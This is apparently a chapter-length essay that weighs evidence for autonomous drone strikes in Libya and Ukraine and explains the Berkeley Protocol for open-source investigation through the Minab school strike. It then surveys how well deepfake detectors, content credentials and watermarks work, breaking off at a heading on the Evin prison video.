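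The panel was arguably right to raise the matter. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), treats the episode as a reason for governments to act after more than a decade of debate about whether to regulate such weapons. If investigators kept quiet until they had a drone's internal records, governments would seldom hear about a new weapon in time. This justifies a warning, but not stating as fact how the drone was programmed. The panel could have kept the warning and prevented much of the confusion by adding half a sentence on where its information came from and how sure it was.

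### Evidence that could show autonomy

A witness on the ground who sees a drone turn and dive may not be able to tell whether a pilot is steering it by video, the software is following a target the pilot marked, or the software found the target itself.

Video of a strike is of limited help in proving that a weapon selected its own target. ZALA Aero, the Russian company that makes the Lancet loitering munition, says it has hit fast Ukrainian sea drones, a task that would suit software that guides the final approach. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the American think tank CSIS, reports that Ukrainian technical specialists who watched the footage doubted that such software was used, because the manoeuvres looked more like a human pilot's. Their opinion is useful, but it is based on flying style, which will become a less reliable indicator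 as the software improves.

Radio monitoring gives firmer evidence. If nearby receivers pick up no signal to or from a drone, a pilot is probably not steering it by radio. But some drones trail a long optical fibre that lets a pilot steer them without radio. A signal doesn't prove human control either, since a drone can transmit its position or video without receiving commands.

A drone's computer may log which objects the software detected, when it locked onto one, and whether an operator's command came first. A log from the drone that made the attack would come close to settling whether it selected its own target, but the explosion often destroys it. Investigators therefore mostly work with drones that failed to explode or were shot down, and those logs describe other flights. The firmware, which is the software stored in the device, shows which functions a drone has and sometimes which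 objects its developers trained it to recognise, but not necessarily which mode the crew selected on a given day.

Testimony from the crew can show which mode a weapon was in, because they selected it. A Lancet operator cited by CSIS described switching on a feature called "Ira" in the last phase of an attack, after which it "takes over and does the job". CSIS found similarly named software, IRRA, in descriptions of the same company's civilian drones, which gives his account some independent support. However, he was describing help with aiming at a target that a person had already chosen.

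Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) recounts a much stronger claim. A Ukrainian drone manufacturer told New Scientist that in a test near Bakhmut two years earlier, ten quadcopters flew towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal writes that the manufacturer "confirmed" this, but adds "if true". The second phrase fits better, because a party to an event cannot corroborate its own account. The manufacturer would know how it had set up the drones, and the admission is awkward because Ukraine's rules currently prohibit full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. But the manufacturer also sells drones, and being first with a working autonomous weapon is good advertising. Flight logs or Russian casualty records would make the claim much easier to accept.

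### Drones recovered in Ukraine

Investigators in Ukraine have far more hardware to examine than the Libya panel had. But the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) found that drones with machine vision still needed an operator.

The V2U, a small Russian attack drone, was the main candidate for an exception. Ukraine's military intelligence agency announced that the drone's key feature is its "ability to autonomously search for and select targets" (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). The agency had found a Chinese Leetop minicomputer in the drone, built around a Jetson Orin, a compact Nvidia module that hobbyists and companies also use for image recognition. According to CSIS, the drone reportedly runs YOLOv5, a freely available program that detects objects in images.

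These parts are good evidence that the V2U can look for targets, but how well it does so is less clear. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* points out that a well-trained system could recognise armoured vehicles and howitzers, which look distinctive on a battlefield. It would have much more trouble with the civilian vehicles that both armies use for transport. United24 Media's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals specifications of Russia’s AI-powered V2U strike drone* reports that an operator can take manual control through a Ukrainian mobile phone SIM card. The wreck of a V2U with this feature could have come from either a piloted or an autonomous attack.

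CSIS reports that V2U drones from June and July 2025 contained cellular modems, while those from October and November had no modem or other external communication system. Nobody could have steered the later drones in flight. In theory, they could have flown to a fixed point and exploded there, but the lack of a modem, together with the recognition software, makes it likely that Russia was sending out drones to choose their own targets. CSIS also calls this "likely" in its summary.

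CSIS is less cautious about a case from May 2025, which it takes as a sign of autonomous target selection and even of group decision-making. Seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. But V2Us that Ukrainian forces intercepted in the following two months still had modems, so operators may have directed the seven by hand. The study's summary also overstates the evidence for how the drones stay together. In the detailed discussion, CSIS suggests that they may recognise markings on one another's wings, and calls this an inference that it cannot confirm, but the summary includes the same idea in "observed battlefield behavior".

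Many of the reports on the V2U, including those from Hubina, United24 Media and Calibre Defence, draw on Ukrainian military intelligence, a party to the war that wants tighter controls on the Western parts in Russian weapons. Other examiners provide a partial check. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist, has inspected recovered V2Us himself, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), although he works closely with the Ukrainian military. Conflict Armament Research, a private firm that traces weapons, is more independent. A press feature reposted as *Ukranian Drones* cites the firm's examinations of downed Russian drones as evidence that Russia is adopting "A.I.-enhanced weapons", a phrase that could describe an aiming aid as well as a drone that picks its own target.

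The Jetson Orin has also been found in weapons that work quite differently. TechSpot's *Russia field-testing new AI drone powered by Nvidia's Jetson Orin supercomputer* describes the remains of an MS001, a variant of the Iranian Shahed drone, which contained both the Nvidia module and a radio modem. Ukrainian military intelligence found another Jetson in a Russian cruise missile. OECD's *Nvidia AI Microcomputer Found in New Russian Missile* (2026), a machine-written database entry, concludes that this "strongly implies AI use in the weapon's operation". That may be right, but the AI might only compare the ground below with stored pictures to keep the missile on course, as the V2U's software also does, in which case the people who launched it would still have chosen the target.

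Recovered hardware is more useful for ruling explanations out than for confirming them. The Russian company Kronshtadt has promoted its large Orion drone as progressing towards autonomy. Ukrainian specialists who dismantled captured Orions found no onboard computer of the kind AI processing typically needs, and CSIS concludes that the Orion works as a conventionally piloted aircraft. The lack of such a computer is strong evidence against autonomy, just as the lack of a radio link is strong evidence against a human pilot. Finding a computer shows only that some kind of AI could have run on it.

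### The Zaporizhzhia strike

The best evidence so far for autonomy in a particular attack comes from Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap drone made of foam and plywood, exploded near a petrol station there and killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. According to CSIS, mass-produced Molniyas have software that keeps following a target after the operator has marked it, even if the signal is lost. But Ukrainian investigators concluded that the drones in this attack had no operator.

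Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, gives their reasons. The drones had cameras but no antennas. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found Jetson Orin modules inside the drones. Because one module was unencrypted, experts were able to see the terrain images that kept the drone on course and read code that they said showed what kinds of target it had been trained to recognise and attack.

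This evidence is much stronger than the evidence about the Kargu-2 because each item makes up for a weakness in another. The missing antennas and the radio silence rule out a pilot on a radio link. Some of the drones failed to explode and stayed largely intact, so investigators are unlikely to have missed a fibre-optic control cable. The code provides evidence of the computer's intended task, which a chip alone could not.

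The evidence about the fatal drone is thinner. Its wreckage does not appear in the Times article. The reporters photographed the Nvidia module in each of two other wrecks that Ukrainian officials showed them. This was an improvement on July, when TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* noted that no independent laboratory had publicly confirmed the chip in a recovered Molniya. But photographs of a module don't show what software is on it, so readers have to trust officials and experts from the country under attack on that point.

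The drone may have exploded before its software selected a target. The investigators believe that a person programs a Molniya to fly to a place, such as a petrol station, and that the software picks the final target, such as a propane tank, as the drone approaches. Kramer (2026), in the original Times report, writes that this drone crashed into a wall while trying to navigate towards the station. The Insider also reports that it failed to get around a nearby building. There is no sign that the software selected the three victims as targets, and they may have died because an unpiloted drone navigated badly.

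According to the investigators, a person chose the petrol station and the drone never reached it, but some accounts of the strike omit this. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), another machine-written entry, states that the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station" and calls this one of the first "confirmed" cases of its kind. The person's choice also matters for responsibility. Someone sent an explosive drone towards a petrol station in a city, and a prosecutor could try to prove that without showing what the software would have done on arrival.

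Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, cited by The Insider, calls the strike the first documented case in which a Russian autonomous drone caused civilian deaths. The strike could still be better documented, because Ukraine has undetonated drones of the same type. If Ukraine let an independent laboratory copy their memory and run the code on images of the petrol station, outsiders could learn what the software would have chosen there, but not whether it chose the target in the actual strike.

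## Open-source investigation under the Berkeley Protocol

Few investigators get to open up a captured drone. Most begin with what is already public, such as a Telegram video, a commercial satellite image, or a contract that a ministry must release on request. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley's law school wrote the main standard for this work, the Berkeley Protocol. They issued an advance version in 2020, after more than 150 consultations with experts and others, and the final version in 2022.

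The Protocol is for people who investigate war crimes, genocide and human rights violations. Many work for tribunals or UN inquiries, but some belong to charities or local groups that find the material first. They need public information because they often start long after the event, cannot enter the country and have no police powers. Their findings may end up in court, so the drafters expected the rules to be stricter than those journalists and campaigners usually follow. The Protocol omits advice on particular software because it would soon have been out of date.

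The Berkeley Protocol defines "open source" more narrowly than the term might suggest. An investigator who reads a soldier's public posts is doing open-source work, but if she messages him and he replies, his answer is closed-source information. Hacked or leaked files posted online are technically open, but there may be legal or ethical limits on using them.

### Searching, capturing and preserving

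The Protocol divides an investigation into six phases: online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and investigative analysis. Investigators may repeat the cycle many times because each discovery can raise new questions.

Online inquiry means searching for new material and monitoring known sources. Investigators should first write down their question, the established facts, their assumptions and what they don't know. They then record which search terms and search engines led them to relevant material. They should also look for exonerating information. If they suspect that a video of a minister is a deepfake, for example, they would look for the original broadcast as well as for accusations of forgery.

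Preliminary assessment is a quick decision about whether to collect an item. The investigator considers whether it is relevant, looks reliable and is safe to download, what legal duties come with keeping it, and how soon it might disappear. Platforms often remove graphic footage, which can be the most valuable evidence of a crime, so the investigator may have to save it before checking it.

For the third phase, collection, the Protocol lists eight things to capture.

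| What to capture | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Web address | Shows where the item was |
| The page's HTML source code | Holds much more than the visible page and helps to authenticate it |
| An image of the full page, with date and time | Shows what the investigator saw |
| Embedded videos and pictures, as separate files | Keeps the media itself, not just a picture of the page |
| Metadata, such as the uploader's ID, upload time and any location tag | Helps to trace and date the item |
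| Comments and profile details, where relevant | Gives context |
| The collector's name, the computer's internet address, any false identity used and the time | Lets a court question how the item was collected |
| Hash value | Reveals later changes to the file |

The first three are the minimum for evidence in court. A screenshot may be enough for an item that only informs the team's own work.

A hash value is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, always produces 64 characters, and changing a single pixel in a picture gives a completely different string. If an investigator hashes a video when she saves it and gets the same result three years later, the file has not changed, provided the method is sound. Researchers can make different files with the same hash under older methods such as MD5, which is why the Protocol advises investigators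 to follow the current technical standard.

A hash cannot show what happened to a file before the hash was calculated, and a fabricated video has a hash just as a genuine one does. A hash also does not protect against a dishonest investigator, who could alter the file and calculate a new one, unless she had already lodged the first hash with someone else. The Protocol also says a hash confirms that content is "unique", which is misleading, because every exact copy of a file has the same hash. Two copies of one video from different platforms will usually have different hashes, because platforms often convert uploaded files.

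In the preservation phase, investigators keep the original untouched and work on a copy. The Protocol cites the usual advice to hold at least three copies on at least two types of storage, with one copy in a different place. Storage decays, so archivists should regularly recalculate the hashes of a random sample of files. They may also have to move material to newer formats and devices so people can still open it when a trial begins years later.

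### Verification and analysis

Verification has three parts. The first, source analysis, concerns the person or account behind an item. Investigators look at the account's posting history, its links to the parties and whether its other posts suggest that the user was in the country concerned. They also try to find the earliest copy of the item, which the Protocol recommends calling the "first copy found online" because the item may have circulated in private groups before anyone posted it publicly.

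Technical analysis examines the file itself. The metadata may show when, where and on what device the file was created, and a forensic examiner may find signs of editing. But social media platforms often strip or replace the metadata, so investigators frequently have to rely on content analysis, the third part. They compare buildings, weather, uniforms and other details with what they can establish independently, including to work out where a picture was taken (geolocation) and when (chronolocation).

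In the sixth phase, investigative analysis, the team combines the verified items to draw conclusions, for example by mapping a series of attacks or the connections between accounts. It also looks for gaps that need another round of searching.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. The school stood beside a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces. Journalists and human rights groups reconstructed much of the attack from public material.

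One video appears to show a cruise missile hitting an Iranian school compound. Bellingcat, an open-source research group, first geolocated it. When NPR checked the video, the sign at the entrance to a clinic and numerous other details matched the site, according to OPB's *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* (2026). This is strong evidence because others can repeat the comparison, and each additional feature in the right position makes a coincidence less likely.

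Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) includes a satellite image taken at 10.23 on the morning of the strikes, before they began, which gives the earliest time they could have happened. In *Two Waves of Bombing* (2026), Bellingcat narrowed the time further by studying the sunlight in several videos.

Astronomers can calculate the sun's position for any place and minute, so investigators can use a shadow to tell the time. If a ten-metre pole casts a ten-metre shadow on level ground, the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. In Minab on 28 February, that happens at about 10 a.m. and again at about 1:50 p.m., and the shadow's direction shows which time it is. The investigator must already know the place and the date, since the sun follows almost the same path on another day of the year. Bellingcat found two waves of strikes and concluded that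 the school was probably hit in the first.

Missile fragments provided separate evidence. The Open Source Munitions Portal's *Fragments of U.S.-Made Missile Seen in Photos Taken by Iran* describes how The New York Times compared photographs of debris with the portal's archive. A motor component and a circuit board matched remains of Tomahawk missiles from earlier conflicts. The match identifies the missile in the photographs, but they came from Iran, a party to the war, and cannot prove where the pieces fell.

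Under the Protocol, investigators should develop several working hypotheses and favour none. At Minab, the obvious rival explanation was that an Iranian missile had hit the school. President Trump blamed Iran, and Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero (2026), of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, checked his claim against the open-source evidence. New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* also examined the claim that the Revolutionary Guard was responsible.

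The best argument against this explanation is that the United States was the only party to the war with Tomahawks. The Tomahawk that Bellingcat and others identified was hitting the Guard's compound rather than the school, so the argument also relies on the timing and pattern of damage. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more targets than earlier reported* found that the attack had also hit the clinic and other buildings nearby, in what looked like a precision strike. It would be a remarkable coincidence if an Iranian missile had gone astray and hit the school during that attack. Bellingcat also cites press reports that a preliminary US military investigation considered an American strike the likely cause. This finding is more credible because the US military had good reason to prefer a different one.

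In September 2026, a UN fact-finding mission reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in the cities of Minab and Lamerd, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). It also concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact", which rules out a stray missile. The mission used satellite images, photographs, video and 73 interviews, though the interviews were for a report that also covered the Iranian government's crimes against its own people. The US government had not answered the mission's requests for information.

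None of this shows why anyone aimed at the school. NPR suggested that the targeting information may have been out of date. This is plausible, because Human Rights Watch's *Investigate Iran School Attack as a War Crime* (2026) found from older satellite images that the wall separating the school from the rest of the compound went up only in 2016. But an old database entry, an analyst's mistake and a bad recommendation from targeting software would all leave the same physical evidence, so the videos, satellite images and fragments could neither confirm nor refute an allegation that AI had picked the school. The answer would have to come from American targeting records or the people who worked with them, and the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation.

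### Restraint, correction and independence

An earlier Bellingcat investigation was careful but came close to overstating its findings. *How a Werfalli Execution Site Was Geolocated* (2017) concerns a video in which gunmen linked to a Libyan commander, Mahmoud al-Werfalli, shoot twenty prisoners. The researchers joined stills from the video into a panorama and matched a hill, patches of vegetation and two sand tracks to satellite imagery. An image from 17 July 2017 also showed fifteen dark spots where the prisoners had been, which Bellingcat judged were very likely blood stains.

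Gisela Pérez de Acha, an investigative reporter who has taught open-source methods at Berkeley, objects to this last step in PITG's *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists*. She argues that such a finding is only a lead until a witness or someone who has examined the stains confirms it. She has a point, because each pixel in the image covers about 30 centimetres of ground and a stain would be only a few pixels across. However, the words "very likely" marked the finding as an inference. The location rests on the match with the terrain, which would stand even if the spots were something else.

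Under the Berkeley Protocol's principle of accuracy, investigators should not exaggerate their conclusions. They should report exculpatory information and gaps in the data, and describe their method in enough detail for others to repeat the work. The principle of humility is that investigators should recognise the limits of their expertise and correct their errors, ideally with a set procedure for people to report them.

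Data minimisation means collecting only what is relevant, necessary and proportionate to the purpose. It protects privacy and saves a team from storing, reviewing and perhaps disclosing thousands of irrelevant files. It matters even more when the evidence is harmful. Every extra copy of a sexual deepfake increases the risk of a leak, so a public record of the case should describe the video rather than host it. But the Protocol also warns against collecting too little, under its principle of preservation. An investigator can follow both principles by securing the few items that prove the case and leaving the rest.

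To be independent, investigators must avoid conflicts of interest and manage those they can't avoid. Disclosing their funding helps readers judge whether they have done so. Investigators should also check their sources for conflicts of interest. A company that sells deepfake detectors, for example, may profit from finding deepfakes, so investigators should ask for its evidence rather than dismiss its findings.

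### Reception by courts and UN inquiries

Courts have been willing to use open-source material, though in some of the best-known cases they did not test it rigorously. The International Criminal Court issued a warrant for al-Werfalli in August 2017. Middle East Eye's *Libyan 'execution chief' at liberty in defiance of ICC warrant* reports that Bellingcat's investigation supported details of the warrant, but a warrant requires only "reasonable grounds to believe". Gunmen killed al-Werfalli in 2021, so no trial judge had to decide whether the video evidence proved his guilt.

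In the case against Ahmad al-Faqi al-Mahdi over the destruction of shrines in Timbuktu, the same court viewed visual evidence on an interactive digital platform. Because he pleaded guilty, his lawyers had little reason to challenge it.

At a contested trial, the head of an investigation may have to explain in person what the team did, which tools it used and why. A judge may exclude material if the investigators violated someone's privacy to get it. Joining a closed group under a false name can also damage a case, even if everything the investigator found there was true.

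UN inquiries use such material more freely, usually alongside interviews. The UN mission on Myanmar drew on open sources, then passed its information to a separate UN body that prepares criminal cases. The Gambia also relied on the mission's reports when it sued Myanmar for genocide at the International Court of Justice. Investigators therefore can't always know which standard of proof their material will have to meet, and recording a web address and a hash at the start is much easier than reconstructing them years later. By 2022 investigators had used the Protocol in work on Syria, Myanmar and Ukraine, according to NSI's *The Berkeley Protocol as a New Guide for Strengthening Digital Investigation Methods* (2022).

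### Criticisms

More broadly, Pérez de Acha complains that the Protocol suits lawyers rather than journalists. She finds its language hard for reporters to follow and thinks it unreasonable to expect a formal chain of custody from someone on a deadline. On data minimisation, she argues that reporters should ask whether a public post is relevant to the story, not whether saving it might infringe someone's legal rights.

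Pérez de Acha is right about the full archive system, which few newsrooms would maintain for every story. But she and the Protocol disagree less than it seems. The Protocol also makes relevance the main test for collecting an item, and it allows a simple screenshot when nobody will need the item as evidence. A reporter who expects a story to end up in court could capture the web address, the source code and the full page in a few minutes. Pérez de Acha wants reporters to archive carefully and verify before publishing.

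A more serious problem, which the drafters acknowledge, is that public material over-represents visible harms. People film evictions in the street, while sexual violence often happens in private, and women who share a phone with male relatives may not discuss it online. Even a search for evidence of rape will mostly find the kinds people talk about most, and may miss attacks on men and boys or rape within marriage. IICI's *Release of the Open-Source Practitioner's Guide to the Murad Code* (2025) announced separate guidance on this subject, which the Berkeley center helped to write.

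The same bias probably affects what the public knows about AI misuse. Thousands of people can see and save a fake video of a president, but a cloned voice on a private phone call leaves nothing online unless the victim reports it. A researcher who counted only public examples would therefore overestimate how common political deepfakes are relative to fraud.

Cost is the other main objection. A team that follows the Protocol in full needs secure equipment, long-term storage, trained staff and support for people who watch violent footage all day. The work is also slow. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* notes that the conflict research group spent months searching open sources to document the Minab dead, while figures from Iranian media ranged from 168 to at least 175.

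Burns warns in *Ukraine, Sudan, Syria, Yemen, America* that such protocols are for organisations and that individuals should not try to implement them alone. Mnemonic, a Berlin-based charity, hosts archives for Syria, Yemen, Ukraine, Iran and Sudan, so smaller groups do not each have to build their own. There is no obvious equivalent for an individual volunteer who records AI incidents.

### What public material can show about AI

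For most claims of AI misuse, the relevant records, such as prompts, target lists and system logs, are private. They are stored on the servers of armies, companies and criminals, and breaking in to get them would not be open-source investigation. Public documents can show which tools someone had. For example, a procurement notice may prove that an army bought targeting software, but not that anyone used it to choose a particular building.

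Investigators can do more when the AI's output is public. If someone posts a fake video, investigators can preserve it, look for the earliest copy and perhaps trace the account. This may establish what happened and who was responsible, but proving that AI made the video takes a different kind of examination. People sometimes reveal their use of AI by accident. An account that posts a chatbot's refusal message in the middle of a political argument is probably using a chatbot, although its owner may have posted the message as a joke. The North Korean IT workers' files on GitHub were discovered through a similar accident.

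The Protocol also treats authorship as less important than it often is in AI misuse cases, on the grounds that investigators can usually authenticate an item without knowing who made it. This works for footage of an air strike, where it matters little who filmed it if the place, time and damage all match. But claims of AI misuse often involve a dispute about how someone made the item.

The drafters anticipated fabrication, and the cover of the 2020 version is a deepfake satellite image. But the Protocol has little specific advice on AI misuse. Where it discusses deep learning, it warns investigators about bias in the tools they use to process their own data. The 2022 text appears to be the latest edition, and no AI supplement seems to have followed. Practitioners are adding AI misuse to their training instead. Tactical Tech's *Open Source Research Methods*, an August 2026 notice for a talk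 by Mnemonic's director, Hadi al Khatib, includes deepfakes alongside the usual cycle of capture, preservation and verification.

A supplement to the Berkeley Protocol could start with the list of things to capture, which suits web pages better than chatbots. A web page normally shows everyone the same text, whereas a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, and the company may replace the model a month later. An investigator documenting a harmful answer would need to save the whole conversation, the model's name and version, the date and any visible settings. She should also repeat the question several times and report how often the harmful answer came back.

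## Showing whether a recording was made by AI

After saving a suspicious recording, investigators still need to find out whether a camera or an AI program made it. They can run the file through forensic software, look for data that a camera or an AI generator attached to it, or check what it shows against independent evidence of the place, time and source. They often need to combine these methods, because one may work on a file where another fails.

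### Forensic detectors

A detector is usually a machine-learning model trained on many real and synthetic files. It picks up statistical differences between them, such as odd textures or lips that don't quite match the sound, and gives each new file a score. The user sets a threshold and treats any file that scores above it as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real recordings, so the claim that a detector catches 95 per cent of fakes means little without its false-alarm rate.

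Researchers often measure detectors by AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real file. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on material that people had come across in 2024. Journalists, fact-checkers and members of the public had submitted much of it to TrueMedia.org, a non-profit detection service, and some came from posts that X users had flagged. The dataset contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Seven people labelled the items, mainly by tracing original sources and looking for signs of manipulation. They left out items they couldn't label, so the dataset lacks the hardest cases.

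The nine open-source detectors in the main comparison had AUCs of at least 0.87 on the academic datasets their developers had used, but on the circulating material none scored above 0.63, and most were close to 0.5. The researchers put the average fall at 50 per cent for video, 48 per cent for audio and 45 per cent for images, although the scores in their table work out at about 41 per cent for video. These percentages understate the loss, because a detector whose AUC falls from 1 to 0.5 does no better than chance.

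Commercial detectors did better. The best of the 22 tested correctly classified 78 per cent of the videos, 89 per cent of the audio and 82 per cent of the images. Contracts prevented the researchers from naming the products, so a newsroom can't use the results to choose one. The audio figure is probably too high, because when the labellers could not trace a clip, they called it fake only if it sounded fake and at least two commercial detectors agreed. Chandra and colleagues estimate that human analysts would reach at least 90 per cent, but they base this on how often two labellers agreed, and both labellers could have been wrong.

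Background music lowered the accuracy of audio detectors by about 18 per cent, even after the researchers had retrained them on similar material, and anyone can add music to a clip. Video detectors performed poorly when only some of the faces were fake.

Tests published in 2026 are even less encouraging about detectors that anyone can download. *LAION-Mobile* (2026) reports results for twelve of them on 10,000 images from a recent benchmark. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of real photographs, none caught more than 13.5 per cent of the fakes. Five did worse than guessing. *DF26* (2026) reports that the AUCs of two video detectors fell from 0.94 and 0.92 on an established benchmark to 0.50 and 0.63 on newer fakes.

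The test most relevant to war reporting is *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), for which researchers generated fake videos of real crises. When set to wrongly flag 5 per cent of real videos, seven detectors caught on average about 3 to 8 per cent of the fakes, depending on the generator, which is about as many as they would have caught by flagging 5 per cent of all videos at random.

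Some commercial products are much better than this. In *SynCred-Bench* (2026), a test on AI-generated images of the kind used in misinformation, Hive AI's detector caught 75.2 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flagged only 0.9 per cent of the real images. Another detector, AI-vs-Real, caught 78.7 per cent of the fakes but also flagged 69.1 per cent of the real images, which makes it nearly useless. Even a detector that scores well can fail when someone is trying to beat it. *VendorBench-100* (2026) cites research in which small, deliberate changes to a file defeated detectors that otherwise performed well.

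### What a flag is worth

Suppose that a detector catches 90 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 10 per cent of real clips, and that 5 per cent of the clips a newsroom checks are fake. Out of 1,000 clips, 50 are fake and 950 are real. The detector flags 45 of the fakes and 95 of the real clips. So 45 of the 140 flagged clips, or about 32 per cent, are fake, and a newsroom that called every flagged clip a deepfake would be wrong about two times in three.

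Suppose the newsroom runs the 140 flagged clips through a second detector with the same error rates. If the two tools make errors independently, the second flags 90 per cent of the 45 fakes (40.5) and 10 per cent of the 95 real clips (9.5). The probability that a clip flagged by both is fake is then 40.5/50, or 81 per cent. But if both tools make the same mistakes, the second flags the same 140 clips and the probability stays at 32 per cent. In practice, the probability is likely to fall between these two figures, because developers often train detectors on similar data and the same heavy compression can confuse both tools.

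The share of fakes among the clips matters as much as the detector. If half the clips are fake, a single flag from the same detector means a 90 per cent probability that the clip is fake. A fact-checker who sees only suspicious material can therefore trust a flag more than a platform can when it scans everything its users upload.

When fakes are rare, a low false-alarm rate matters more than a high catch rate. At the rates Hive AI's detector achieved in *SynCred-Bench*, one flag would raise the probability that a clip is fake from 5 per cent to about 81 per cent, even though the detector misses a quarter of the fakes. That is the same increase as from two independent flags in the example. A flag from a tool that catches 6 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of real clips would raise the probability only from 5 to about 6 per cent. A clean result from such a tool is just as uninformative,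 since nearly all fakes get one too.

### Content credentials and watermarks

A camera or AI generator can attach a signed record to a file when creating it, which offers an alternative to searching for traces of AI afterwards. The main standard for these records, known as "content credentials", comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an alliance of technology and media companies. A compatible camera records details such as the device and the time, calculates a hash of the picture and signs the record with a secret key. Editing programs can add their own signed entries, and an AI generator can record that it made the picture. Anyone who receives the file can check who signed the credentials and whether the picture has changed since.

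A valid signature does not prove that the scene was real, because someone could point a compatible camera at a screen playing a deepfake. More often, there are no credentials to check. Many devices never add them, screenshots don't carry them over, and platforms may strip them out. In *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*, Wojciak and anlen (2025) of WITNESS, a human rights organisation that specialises in video evidence, found that provenance systems were still far from widely adopted.

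Missing credentials are therefore not evidence of fakery. But Starling Lab (2026), a research group at Stanford, warns that once jurors know about C2PA, lawyers may be able to make them especially sceptical of pictures without it. This would hurt people who filmed a crime on an ordinary phone.

A watermark is a mark in the content itself, either a visible logo or a faint pattern in the pixels or sound that only matching software can find. OpenAI's video generator Sora adds a moving logo. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports that free online services for removing it appeared within weeks of Sora's launch. The article describes a test by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard's own account, *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026), reports that three leading chatbots failed to recognise Sora videos without the logo in 78 to 95 per cent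 of prompts. When the logo was intact, Google's Gemini identified every video, but Grok still missed 30 per cent.

Hidden watermarks are generally harder to remove than visible logos, but they help only if the generator's developer adds them. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave them out. A visible logo can also mislead, since anyone can paste one onto real footage to discredit it.

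### Checking the place, time and source

The methods of the Berkeley Protocol still work when compression has destroyed every technical trace. If a supposedly new video shows a building that was demolished last year, the video is false, whatever result a detector gives. These checks also catch real footage with a false caption, which a perfect AI detector would pass as genuine. *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence*, by Jenkins, Lamers James and Hausknecht, mentions a video that purported to show the Israeli embassy in Bahrain on fire.

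A forger can give an AI generator a photograph of a real place. The resulting video may show the place accurately enough for an investigator to geolocate it, even though the video is fake. A leaked phone call may contain nothing that anyone can locate or date. Even when a check proves a recording false, it may not show whether the forger used AI or ordinary editing software.

### WITNESS's response force

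Few local newsrooms have good forensic software or someone who can interpret the results. In March 2023 WITNESS launched the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which connects fact-checkers, journalists and rights groups with specialists who analyse suspicious material. A pilot drew on about 40 experts from universities and companies, according to GIJN's *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes*. Four of the six cases it investigated in depth were audio fakes. WITNESS's *Public Comment on the Role of Generative AI in Elections* (2026) lists later work in Ghana, India, Georgia, Bolivia and several other countries.

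The specialists are valuable partly because they can explain a detector's mistakes. In one Georgian case, a video was presented as evidence against protesters, and the initial analysis flagged it as AI. The experts found only blurring and a red circle that someone had drawn around a key detail. In Bolivia, a native Spanish-speaking linguist helped confirm from speech rhythms and grammar that a recording of former president Evo Morales was authentic. One team generated its own AI version of a Bolivian businessman's voice to compare with a leaked recording.

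The force cannot always tell whether a recording was made by AI. A clip appeared to show the Russian politician Vladimir Medinsky making an obscene gesture during peace negotiations, but its resolution was too low for a conclusive result. Experts working on Khmer and Libyan Arabic recordings warned that detectors had too little training in those languages. Some experts did not speak the language they were judging, so they had to rely on the software and could not spot its errors.

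Even a reliable finding that a voice is not synthetic does not show that it belongs to the supposed speaker. Wojciak and anlen point out that a human impersonator would leave no trace of AI. Chandra and colleagues had the same difficulty labeling their data, and consider it impossible to tell a highly skilled impersonator from a synthetic voice from an implausible recording alone. The Kolkata phone call raised the same problem, but the victim had no recording.

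In April 2025 the organisation turned its experience into a benchmark, which anlen and Wojciak (2025), in *TRIED*, describe. It is a checklist for judging detection tools rather than a collection of test files, and it has six parts:

- coping with real conditions, such as compressed video and noisy audio
- explaining results clearly
- being accessible to the people who need the tool
- working fairly across languages and groups
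- staying effective as generators change
- fitting into a wider process of verification

These are sensible things to ask of a developer, and technical benchmarks don't cover most of them. A tool can be accurate and still be no use to a fact-checker who can't afford it or understand its score. But a developer's assurances are weak evidence, so a buyer also needs measured error rates on the kind of material it will use the tool on.

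### The Evin prison video

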